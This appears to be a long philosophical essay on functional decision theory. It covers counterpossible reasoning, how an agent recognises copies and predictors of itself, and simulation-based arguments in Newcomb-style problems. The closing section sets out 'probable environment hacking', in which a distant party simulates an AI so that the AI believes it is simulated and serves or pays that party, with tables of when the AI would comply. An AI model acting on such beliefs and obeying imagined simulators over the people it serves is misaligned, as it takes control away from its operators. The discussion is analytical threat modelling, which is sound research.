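Critics of one-boxing often argue that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem have the same structure, so anyone who one-boxes should also refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a CDT agent would treat the two problems differently if it could commit in advance. If offered the chance before the prediction to bind itself to take one box, it would accept, because that causes the box to be full. If offered the chance before the cancer spreads to bind itself not to smoke, it would decline, because that does nothing for its health.

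Causal decision theorists also argue that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better whatever is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this depends on what we hold fixed. Switching to two boxes always gains $1,000 if we hold the prediction fixed, but loses almost $1 million if we instead hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches the act. Each theory has its own version of dominance, so an appeal to dominance can't settle which theory is right.

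Levinstein and Soares prefer to test the theories on Death in Damascus. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already chosen a city, using a perfect prediction of where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and your life is worth $1,000 to you. If you expect to stay, CDT favours fleeing, but once you expect to flee, it favours staying. FDT recommends staying, because Death's destination depends on F, so he will find you in either city and fleeing would only lose you the dollar.

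In Arif Ahmed's variant, fleeing is free, and for $1 you can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict and use it to choose the city. Under CDT, the coin is worth $499 and at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more, so CDT recommends keeping the dollar and facing certain death. Under FDT, each city is worth $0 and the coin is worth $499, so FDT recommends buying the coin, as does EDT.

### Where the graph comes from

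Whoever devised each of these examples also drew its graph. Levinstein and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this draws no arrow from F to the prediction, and takes both boxes. The agent uses the same formula as in the standard problem, where it takes only one box, so the different recommendation comes entirely from the missing arrow.

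Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They wanted an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so their formula takes the graph of subjunctive dependences as an input.

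Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, divide the problem in two. One part is building the graph, which includes recognizing which physical systems compute the agent's function, F. Listing exact copies of the agent would not be enough. For example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. That opponent isn't a copy, but its action in the graph should depend on F and on a separate source of randomness.

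The agent also has to know which other mathematical facts would change if F's output did. If F returned something else, so would a program instructed to copy F's output. It is less clear what would happen to a program that never mentions F but whose output is correlated with F's, or to another agent that relies on a rough model of F. A deterministic calculation can't give a different result unless some step in it does, and the same step may occur in any number of unrelated calculations. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic the supposition violates and how far the consequences extend, and they are not sure that the question has an answer.

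Schwarz shows why the extent of the change matters. Suppose FDT returns one act for one problem and a different act for a second. If we can't hold the second answer fixed when we imagine a different answer to the first, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein add that we can imagine internet cryptography failing if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and that imagining this would still seem sensible after a proof that they differ. These examples suggest that people have usable ways of reasoning like this. But an agent that has nearly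 finished deliberating may know which action it won't take, whereas a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether the conjecture or its negation is impossible.

### Supposing a different function

An agent could instead ask what would happen if it made its decisions with a different function. This supposition isn't impossible, since programs can have different code. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that goes through a list of decision functions, estimates how well it would do with each, and then acts as the best one would. But the agent's actual function, d, is the one that searches the list, and it isn't on the list.

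In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled d, the agent's actual decision function. If the agent imagines only that it runs some other function f, the prediction about d does not change, and taking both boxes appears to pay $1,000 more than taking one. To favour one-boxing, the agent must also imagine that the predictor predicted f's output instead. That amounts to imagining that d returns what f returns, which is the impossible supposition the agent was trying to avoid.

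### Whether impossible suppositions have informative answers

Philosophers disagree about whether conditionals with impossible "if" parts can ever be false. Vacuists hold that they are all true. This follows from the standard account of Lewis and Stalnaker, because an impossible "if" part holds in no possible world, so nothing could make the conditional false. Non-vacuists hold that some are true and others false. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) defend non-vacuism in *Williamson on Counterpossibles* with an example adapted from Daniel Nolan. Squaring the circle is impossible, but it seems true that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have.

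Timothy Williamson (2018), in *Counterpossibles*, defends vacuism and blames such impressions on a fallible rule of thumb that people use for conditionals. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses his example of someone who answered 11 when asked for 5 + 7. Non-vacuists think that if 5 + 7 were 13, this person would still have got the sum wrong. Williamson thinks such judgements tend to prove wrong when we think them through. Since 5 + 7 is also 12, the supposition makes 12 equal to 13, and therefore 0 equal to 1. Someone who gave 0 right answers would then have given 1.

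By contrast, *Against Vacuism* starts from cases in science that seem to require useful reasoning from impossible assumptions, and argues that such reasoning extends to mathematics.

If vacuism were true, an agent that used these conditionals directly would be unable to choose. Levinstein and Soares first write the value of an action as a sum over states of the world, multiplying each state's utility by the probability that the state would hold if the agent's algorithm returned that action. A vacuist who knew every logical truth would assign probability 1 to every such conditional about an action that the algorithm does not return.

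If the algorithm returns one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,002,000 ($1,001,000 for the full box plus $1,000 for the empty one) and one-boxing is worth $990,000. If the algorithm returns two-boxing, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. The formula always gives the higher value to the option that the algorithm doesn't return, so no output can satisfy it.

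But vacuism is a claim about what "would" means, and a decision theory needn't use the English word. Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about English conditionals and specify the supposition they want. A vacuist could accept FDT's graph as a tool for making decisions, but would still need to know where the arrows go.

### Impossible worlds

Non-vacuists usually keep the standard account and add impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* uses the term for worlds that are not possible in any sense, where even a law such as non-contradiction may fail. In Berto and colleagues' system, possible worlds obey classical logic, but at an impossible world each sentence is directly assigned true or false, regardless of what the other sentences imply. Many non-vacuists also adopt Nolan's condition that every possible world is closer to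 ours than any impossible one. Conditionals with possible antecedents then behave as before, because the closest worlds where the antecedent is true are all possible.

This would allow an agent to say that if its function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and to deny that it would be full. But it permits either statement and gives the agent no way to work out which is right. Berto and colleagues reject the rule that whatever follows logically from what would be true under a supposition would also be true under it, because with impossible suppositions that rule would let any contradiction imply any other. An agent might accept that if F returned "two boxes", the predictor would have foreseen it, and that she leaves the box empty whenever she foresees it, but it still could not automatically conclude that the box would be empty.

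Replacing one name with another for the same thing can also make a true conditional of this kind false. The Morning Star is the Evening Star. Berto and colleagues accept that if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken. They don't accept that astronomy would be mistaken if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, since logic would then be at fault. This seems reasonable for planets but causes a problem for FDT, which needs "the function I compute" and "the function the predictor computed" to change together when they name the same function. In an impossible world, one may return "two boxes" while the other returns "one box". Impossible worlds alone don't rule this out, so an FDT agent must add a rule that does.

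*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, June 2026) restores some of the lost reasoning by distinguishing kinds of impossibility. It sorts worlds into three layers. The innermost contains worlds that are possible in the ordinary sense. The next contains worlds that break a necessary truth about the nature of things but still obey classical logic, such as a world where water isn't H₂O. The outermost contains worlds where logic itself breaks down. A selection function picks the worlds in which to check a conditional, and it cannot go further out than the "if" part requires.

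Huang and Wen give an example for each layer. If I had missed the bus, water would still be H₂O, because missing a bus is possible and water is H₂O in every world of the innermost layer. If water were XYZ (a philosopher's name for an imaginary substance), we would need the middle layer, where water need not be H₂O but we can still use classical logic. If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would need the outermost layer, where even the truth of "A and B" no longer depends on the truth of A and of B.

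In the basic system, the selection function may select no world, and the conditional is then automatically true, as it is for a vacuist. An extended version, SCP1, requires the function to select at least one world. The claim that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured if Hobbes had squared the circle can then be false. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a formula is valid.

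The supposition that a program returns 1, when it actually returns 2, naturally belongs in the outermost layer with the squared circle. The agent would then have no general rules for deducing what is in Newcomb's box, and whoever built the model would have to specify it. Treating arithmetic as separate from logic could move the supposition inward and preserve classical reasoning. But some law of arithmetic that helps determine the program's output would have to fail, and the system doesn't specify which. Stratification is most useful for suppositions about gold and water, which don't threaten classical logic.

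Schwarz also worries that an agent's beliefs under an impossible supposition may not be probabilities. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that its function does not return the supposed output. It would then be certain of both the axioms and a claim that contradicts them.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, proposes distinguishing the agent's own "not" and "and" from those of the theorist who describes the agent. An agent that supposes both A and not-A can be understood as trying out a different meaning for "not". In the theorist's terms there is no contradiction, and the probabilities still add up. On this view, an agent works out what would follow from an impossibility by exploring other interpretations of its words. Kocurek concedes that which interpretations are reasonable depends on context,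 which leaves part of the problem unsolved. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to reinterpret "what my function returns" so that the predictor's model changes too.

### Suppositions about what kind of agent one is

Schwarz doesn't see why FDT needs an impossible supposition. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Such agents could exist, so the supposition is an ordinary one. In Newcomb's problem, if I were the kind of agent who takes one box, a predictor who had studied me would probably have noticed and filled that box. Schwarz offers this as a clearer version of FDT, but he rejects the theory and would still take both boxes.

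Kocurek, who also favours CDT, traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in "my decision algorithm". The number eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there could have been nine. Similarly, the particular function I compute could not have returned a different output, but "my algorithm" could have, if the phrase means whatever algorithm I have in the situation I am imagining. Kocurek argues that this second reading is enough to yield FDT's verdicts. The algorithm comes before both the act and the prediction, so a different algorithm would have led to a different prediction, but it would not have changed whether I was born with a lesion.

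The two readings coincide only under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, which is roughly that the agent is certain it would still have its actual algorithm whatever that algorithm returned. This assumption rarely holds for people, because they usually don't know what algorithm they use. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned it through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. The assumption is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, which is the kind of agent FDT was intended for. Kocurek suggests that such agents might learn by trial which graphs lead to good results in typical situations.

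Even a program that knows every line of its own code can ask what would have happened if its programmers had released a different version. It must imagine that the difference existed before the predictor examined the program, because a later change would not affect what is in the box.

Sjölander builds that timing into an ordinary causal model. One variable, D, is the decision theory a person follows. D influences the person's act and may influence the prediction, for instance through eye movements, body language or brain activity that the predictor can measure. Age, sex and education may influence both D and the prediction. The model has no arrow from the act to the prediction. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, perhaps through schooling, to give people the highest average payoff.

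Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs are correct, and that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Compared with followers of EDT, followers of CDT always gain x but lose zΔ on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor knows only people's age and education, changing their decision theory doesn't affect the prediction, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the prediction depends entirely on the decision theory, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. If we also assume that theories which always lead to the same act lead to the same predictions, every theory that always one-boxes does as well as EDT. In the smoking lesion model, the decision theory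 has no effect on the lesion, so promoting a theory that recommends not smoking could protect people only if smoking itself caused cancer. Sjölander's model allows for that, but the original story rules it out.

Sjölander's model needs no counterlogicals, and an experiment could in principle measure Δ. But the model addresses a policy-maker's question, since a person who already follows some theory, and whose behavior has already been predicted, can't go back and change D.

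All three approaches lead to a different choice from FDT when two programs match by coincidence. Suppose two companies that have never been in contact write identical programs, and the programs meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each knowing that the other is identical. If one had been a different kind of agent, run other code, or followed another decision theory, the other would have been the same. Defecting is better under each of these suppositions, so both programs defect and get 1 each. An FDT agent supposes instead that the shared function returns "cooperate", and gets 2.

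The same feature produces FDT's strange advice to have children in Schwarz's story of the man deciding whether to do so. When the man supposes that FDT gave a different output, he must also suppose that his father, who followed FDT too, chose differently. If he instead supposes only that he is a different kind of agent, his father's choice stays the same and he can remain childless. An agent that wants to cooperate with the stranger's identical program but ignore the father needs a reason to draw an arrow to the stranger's choice and not to the father's.

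## How an agent tells copies and predictors of itself from everything else

An agent that draws these arrows for itself can make two kinds of mistake, and opponents can benefit from either. It can leave out something that depends on its decision, such as a copy running on another company's server, or include something that doesn't, such as an opponent that resembles the agent only in how it talks.

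### What each mistake costs

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability m, whichever move that is. The agent then gets 2m on average by cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m by defecting, so cooperating is better only when m is above Lewis's threshold of 0.75. The opponent gets 3 − m on average if the agent cooperates and m if it defects.

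| m | Agent cooperates | Agent defects | Opponent, if agent cooperates | Opponent, if agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

An opponent whose true m is 70% has a strong motive to pass for 80%. If it succeeds, the agent cooperates when it should defect and gets 0.2 less on average, while the opponent's average rises from 0.7 to 2.3. The opponent prefers the agent to cooperate at every value of m, so its claims about their similarity are very weak evidence. Underestimating m is also harmful, since two exact copies that each put m at 70% will both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2.

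A record of matching moves can also mislead, because an opponent that always defects has matched every defector it ever met. The agent needs to know how much its own cooperation raises the chance that the other cooperates. If that chance is c when the agent cooperates and d when it defects, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 1 + 2d, so cooperating is better when c − d is more than one half. Against an unconditional defector, both chances are zero. An agent that mistakes the defector for a copy of itself and cooperates gets 0 instead of 1, and the defector gets 3 instead of 1.

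Suppose the agent is sure that its opponent is either an exact copy or an unconditional defector posing as one. It should cooperate if the opponent is probably a copy. Impostors can therefore exploit copies as long as they make up less than half the population. Above half, an agent that can't tell them apart does better by defecting against everyone, and the real copies lose the benefit of each other's cooperation.

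In the counterfactual blackmail case, an agent that fails to notice that the researcher's threat depends on its own decision pays $100 million, although the researcher would never have threatened an agent that would refuse. An agent that sees such a dependence where there is none refuses to pay, and loses $150 million instead of $100 million when the blackmailer releases the virus. So a blackmailer who has studied the agent's code wants to look like one who hasn't, whereas an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants to look more like the agent than it is. An agent that assumed similarity whenever it was in doubt would resist the blackmailer but be fooled by an opponent that only appeared similar.

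### Why copies and predictors are hard to recognize

Two programs with the same text and the same input are obviously copies. But two programs can compute the same function even if their texts have almost nothing in common, because one is written in another programming language or has been deliberately scrambled. Conversely, changing one word can turn a program that cooperates into one that defects. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

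Particular cases can still be easy. Suppose the agent sits in a red room and its twin in a blue one, and the twin's program is written in the same language as the agent's, except that capital and small letters are swapped. The agent may be able to prove that this translation never changes what a program does, and that its own program treats the two colours alike. It can then conclude that if it cooperates, so does its twin, without first working out what either of them will do.

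Often a predictor isn't running anything like the agent's program. MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that someone could predict your choice in Newcomb's problem from your nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. A predictor could also paint the transparent box green, knowing that you find green hard to resist. If FDT treats these as mere correlations, it recommends taking both boxes in most of the Newcomb problems that could arise, even though the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method.

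Defenders of FDT can accept this, as Levinstein and Soares do when the predictor looks only at eye colour. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, thinks there are also cases in between. Perhaps one Scot in ten, including you, read a certain fairy tale as a child, and the tale is part of why you take both boxes. If you imagine choosing differently, you should perhaps imagine the tale's other readers doing so too. This dependence is real, but it may be too small to change a forecast about Scots in general.

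MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation must flip at some arbitrary point. If a brain lesion influences both what people choose and whether the opaque box is full, FDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that a person looks at the lesion, works out what you will do, and fills the box accordingly. If that person counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking only the opaque box. But the person could understand less and less of what they are doing, until a tiny change in that understanding alters the recommendation. One reader answered that a person who only reads the lesion doesn't make the lesion depend on your decision, so FDT recommends two boxes throughout. The reader also said that sudden switches are ordinary, since a traveller comparing two hotels will change her mind at some exact price.

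The comparison with hotels is only partly convincing. At the price where the traveller switches, the hotels are almost equally good, so a one-cent difference matters little. But if dependence were all or nothing, a tiny change in the predictor would shift the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The difficulty goes away if dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow for imperfect models, because the advantage of one-boxing then grows smoothly from below zero as dependence increases. However, nobody has said how to measure the degree of dependence.

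### Whether there is a fact about which function a system computes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare copies to two calculators working out the same sum. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, which is a different function. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, it computes the same function in another notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which description is correct. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor's computer runs your algorithm, and that FDT recommends one box or two depending on how we choose to read the output.

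Philosophers have long disagreed about when a physical object performs a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* begins with a simple account that goes back to Hilary Putnam. On this account, an object performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that each physical step mirrors a computational one. For example, suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. If we label the first and third "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock has computed the sequence 0101. Some philosophers argue that, on this account, any sufficiently complex object performs every computation in a very broad class, which could include the agent's decision function. In MacAskill's example, part of the US economy happens to correspond to the agent's algorithm, so supposing that the agent decided differently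 would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

Stricter accounts limit which physical states can be paired with which computational states. A counterfactual account requires the steps to hold also in circumstances that did not arise. The rock fails because at the same temperature in the evening it might cool instead of warming. A causal account requires each state to bring about the next, and the rock fails again because the sun causes its temperature to change. David Chalmers also requires a separate physical component for each part of the computation. Even under these limits, every object computes something. Anderson and Piccinini therefore proposed a robust mapping account in 2024, which requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock's temperature carries too much, since it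 shows how far the sequence has progressed, which a bare "0" or "1" does not.

These accounts rule out the rock, and probably the economy. They don't settle the case of the foreign calculator, which seems to meet all of these conditions under either reading of its minus sign. That ambiguity looks harmless, though, because the agent can draw its arrow without deciding whether to call the two functions the same. A reader of MacAskill's essay replied that the two calculators are isomorphic (their parts correspond one to one). If you output "two-box" while your French simulation outputs "deux boîtes", you can still work out what follows from each pair of outputs. Similarly, anyone who learns that our calculator shows 7336 knows that the foreign one shows −7336, whatever the sign means there.

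FDT still needs a criterion for which correspondences count. Someone could match a rock's temperatures to the agent's decisions, but only by working out the decisions first and then choosing labels to fit. A short translation fixed before anyone knows the decisions can't be fitted to them in this way. One of the restricted accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a roughly similar test, favouring mappings for which a short program can convert the physical description into the computational one. This would make being a copy a matter of degree, with no sharp line between a long translation and an invented one. Demski agrees that the missing criterion is a serious problem for FDT, but he thinks others need one too, such as anyone who believes that whether a creature suffers depends on the computations in its brain. This argument won't persuade someone who rejects that view of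 the mind.

Soares narrows the task by distinguishing a whole person from the decision procedure that person applies to a simple problem. Two people playing a coordination game may do the same arithmetic and choose alike, even if they would draw quite different pictures to make a child laugh. On Soares's view, neither player controls the other, because the calculation they share determines both choices. A predictor who could never guess what someone would draw may find it easy to tell whether that person will take one box in Newcomb's problem. Soares accepts that when people are still wavering over Newcomb's problem, much more about them affects their choice, including whichever argument they heard last.

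The distinction explains how a predictor could track a decision without copying a brain. It also means that an opponent could run exactly the same short calculation as the agent, then defect whenever the answer is "cooperate", which is the opposite of what the agent wants. So the agent must not only find its procedure inside another system but also trace what that system does with the result.

### Whether the agent may itself be the simulation

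Neal argues that you may be the predictor's simulation, which gives a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box without adding a new kind of arrow to the causal graph. If you are equally likely to be the simulated participant or the real one, and want the real one to do well, Neal calculates that one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, however accurate the simulation is. The simulated and real participants both face the choice, so if both take one box the total benefit is $999,000, the difference between leaving with $1,000,000 and leaving with $1,000.

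*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that an agent that might be a simulation can affect either its own physical act or the prediction, but never both. An FDT agent, by contrast, supposes that both change together.

They also extend the idea to weaker predictors. Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time because she tosses a coin first. On tails she simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads she fills it at random. "Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about how likely you are to be the simulation. Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2, since you were going to face the boxes either way, and split it equally between the real you and the simulated one, so the probability that you are the simulation is 1/4. Thirders count the places where you might be, one after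 heads and two after tails, and give each a probability of 1/3.

Both answers are far above the one in a thousand that one-boxing requires, so the dispute matters only for predictors barely better than chance. If the predictor simulates you with a small probability e and otherwise fills the box at random, her accuracy is 0.5 + e/2. A thirder who follows CDT takes one box once the accuracy exceeds 50.05%, exactly as EDT recommends, while a halfer does so only above about 50.1%. The thirder's agreement with EDT is consistent with a result by Piccione and Rubinstein. When all dependence comes from exact copies, the policy that is best in advance is always among those that CDT accepts when combined with a general form of thirding, though CDT may accept others too.

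Many dependences don't look like simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea, who faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora makes her choice twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with the same probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. That would make six simulations across the two choices, so a thirder in Dorothea's place gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea.

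Simulations can reproduce only certain polynomials exactly, but Cooper and colleagues prove that a series of simulations can approximate any continuous dependence. They also give a more general way of assigning the probabilities, which works whenever the dependence has a derivative. None of their methods covers sudden jumps, such as the one created by Nozick's original predictor, which left the box empty for anyone who randomized even slightly. They show that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about where one is will always make CDT compatible with the best policy.

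All of this still depends on the simulated agent caring what the real one receives. A selfish simulation will probably cease to exist once it has chosen, so a selfish agent should decide as if it were real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. An earlier forum essay, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, concedes that this could be where the theory fails, but adds that a designer would probably want an agent to care about its real counterpart. Neal finds indifference hard to make sense of even in people. The simulated participant thinks almost exactly as the real one does and is never sure of not being the real one. Who we are also changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would seem to have no reason to care about their own future self. Many people would say that they expect to become their future self and do not expect to become a duplicate,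 so I doubt

that this argument will persuade everyone who is selfish.

Whether you can tell if you are the simulation also depends on what the simulation sees. In MacAskill's Bomb case, suppose the predictor simulated you looking at an empty Left box. If you now see a bomb, you know that you are real and that she has made her one mistake, so you can take Right without giving up the better policy. If she simulated you looking at a bomb, you can't tell whether you are real or simulated. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observed that a selfish person would still take Right, reasoning that only a real person can burn. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world, which don't specify which person is "me".

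Another objection is that you know you are conscious and the simulation may not be, in which case you must be real. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious, and grants that if it weren't, you should treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. But an accurate simulation has to reproduce your reasoning, including the step from "I am conscious" to "I am real", so an unconscious simulation would wrongly conclude that it is real. The objection therefore works only for someone who thinks we have direct knowledge of our own consciousness that our reasoning doesn't reveal.

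Neal also shows that the real and simulated participants need not make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and each participant can randomize independently. The best policy is then to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000, because one simulation that takes both boxes won't change the majority. This policy earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

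Neal notes that a predictor could perfectly predict the choice of an AI running on an ordinary digital computer by duplicating its state and running the duplicate faster in the same artificial surroundings. This remains fanciful for people. He leaves open whether the right decision for such an AI is the same as for a person. He also sets aside the worry, which he says would be a major one in practice, that there may be no real participant and no money. An opponent could deliberately encourage that doubt by running many simulations.

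Under this reading, the agent still has to recognize predictors. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nobody has simulated the agent, because it may matter only that the prediction behaves as the agent does. The agent must then decide which things in the world behave as it does, which is the question it started with.

### Learning from evidence who is similar

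Perhaps an agent could learn from experience which things are copies or predictors of itself. Demski suggests that a robot that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to learn that it controls the other player than to learn that the two run on separate computers. Earlier proposals often let the players read each other's source code, and some later work gives them a score for how similar they are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses neither source code access nor a similarity score.

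A standard learning agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. An "embedded Bayesian agent" has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. It predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe, and updates on both. Its own behaviour can therefore be evidence about how others will behave. Two agents may be alike because they share a base model or genes, or because they independently found the same solution to a similar task.

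Suppose an agent gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that its opponent runs the same policy, and 80% to the hypothesis that their moves are unrelated and match half the time. It expects a match with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so it defects. It then sees records of both agents' moves in earlier problems, where neither could observe the other. Each match doubles the odds that the opponent runs the same policy. After two matches the probability of another is exactly 0.75, and after three it is about 0.83, so the agent cooperates. A single mismatch would rule out an exact copy.

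Meulemans and colleagues define functional similarity as information that two agents' policies share. In one version, the agents are similar to the extent that a single short program can describe both. Their ideal agent has a Solomonoff prior, which assigns higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the ideal agent expects some similarity before it sees any evidence.

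That expectation could lead to large losses. An impostor that imitates the agent until the stakes are high and then defects has the same record as a true copy before it defects, so the agent can distinguish them only by its prior. Under a Solomonoff prior, each extra bit in a program halves its probability, so if the rule about when to defect takes twenty bits, the impostor starts out about a million times less likely than the copy. But description length is a poor guide to how common such impostors are, and the agent would do better if it also considered that an opponent looking for profit, which takes few words to describe, might arrive at such a rule on its own.

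The main theorem says that embedded Bayesian agents converge to something close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. This requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true universe, with all the agents in it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee convergence for an agent whose hypotheses leave out the impostor. The requirement is hard to meet because the agents model each other, so each would need hypotheses as complex as itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet it for ideal agents by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. No real computer can run such an agent, but Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to current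 foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together.

These agents choose as EDT recommends, which is why they cooperate with a twin. But they cannot tell from a learned correlation alone whether it comes from a shared procedure or from a common cause like the smoking lesion. The evidential blackmailer exploits agents that pay because paying is evidence of a good outcome.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee that agents recognize their copies. Suppose two copies start by defecting against each other. Each sees the other defect every time, which is consistent with the other being a copy or an agent that always defects. As long as neither tries cooperating, both can predict every move correctly and keep getting a payoff of 1 each.

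## Using simulations to change what an agent believes about its world

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it might be a simulation has a reason to take one box, which earns it a million dollars. An opponent could exploit the same belief. Suppose a distant party runs many simulations of an AI and gives each one exactly the inputs that the real AI receives. The AI can't tell which of them it is, so it may conclude that it is probably simulated. Whoever runs a simulation decides what happens in it next, so the AI would then be acting on facts that the distant party controls, even though that party has never touched its hardware or sent it a message.

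Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking". He credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with noticing it as a security problem, and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. For example, an AI might be designed to do what its programmers want, and to identify its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it decides that a simulator probably causes those keystrokes, it will serve the simulator while still following its original instructions exactly.

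Yudkowsky expects the attack to work if the AI meets three conditions. First, it reasons about what causes its inputs, treating itself as part of the world. Second, it thinks distant superintelligences probably use something like FDT and care about what happens in its part of the universe. Third, its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so changing those beliefs changes what it tries to do.

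The distant party may not have to run any simulations, because the AI revises its beliefs based on its own forecast of what that party would do. A party that follows FDT has a reason to choose to run them, because an AI with a good model of it will expect the simulations and revise its beliefs. The party would most like the AI to expect simulations without having to use the resources to run them. But an AI with an accurate model would foresee that too, so the bluff works only if the AI's model is rough.

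### How the choice depends on credence, stakes and policy

Suppose there are 999 simulations that the AI cannot distinguish from its own situation, and it assigns equal probability to being the original and to being each simulated copy. Its probability of being the original is then 1/1,000.

If the agent isn't sure that anyone runs the simulations, its confidence that it is the original depends on whether it is a halfer or a thirder. Suppose it puts the chance that someone runs them at 1%. A halfer remains 99% confident that it is the original. A thirder gives the original a weight of 1 and the 999 simulations a total weight of 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, so its probability of being the original is only about 9%. The attack therefore works on a thirder that only slightly suspects somebody is running simulations.

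Suppose the simulators want the AI to hand over its resources. In a simulation, refusing brings a penalty of 1. In reality, nobody can punish a refusal, and the AI loses 500 by handing over the resources. With 999 simulations, complying has an expected loss of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.999, so the AI complies. If the real resources are worth 10,000, complying has an expected loss of 10, so the AI refuses, even though it is still 99.9% sure it is in a simulation.

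An AI that chooses a policy rather than individual actions adds up the losses everywhere that policy operates. It must also consider whether the simulators would still go ahead if they expected it to refuse.

| | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By credence, 500 at stake** | 0.5 | 0.999 | Comply |
| **By credence, 10,000 at stake** | 10 | 0.999 | Refuse |
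| **By policy, 500 at stake, simulators go ahead regardless** | 500 | 999 | Comply |
| **By policy, 500 at stake, simulators leave refusers alone** | 500 | 0 | Refuse |

The last row has the structure of counterfactual blackmail.

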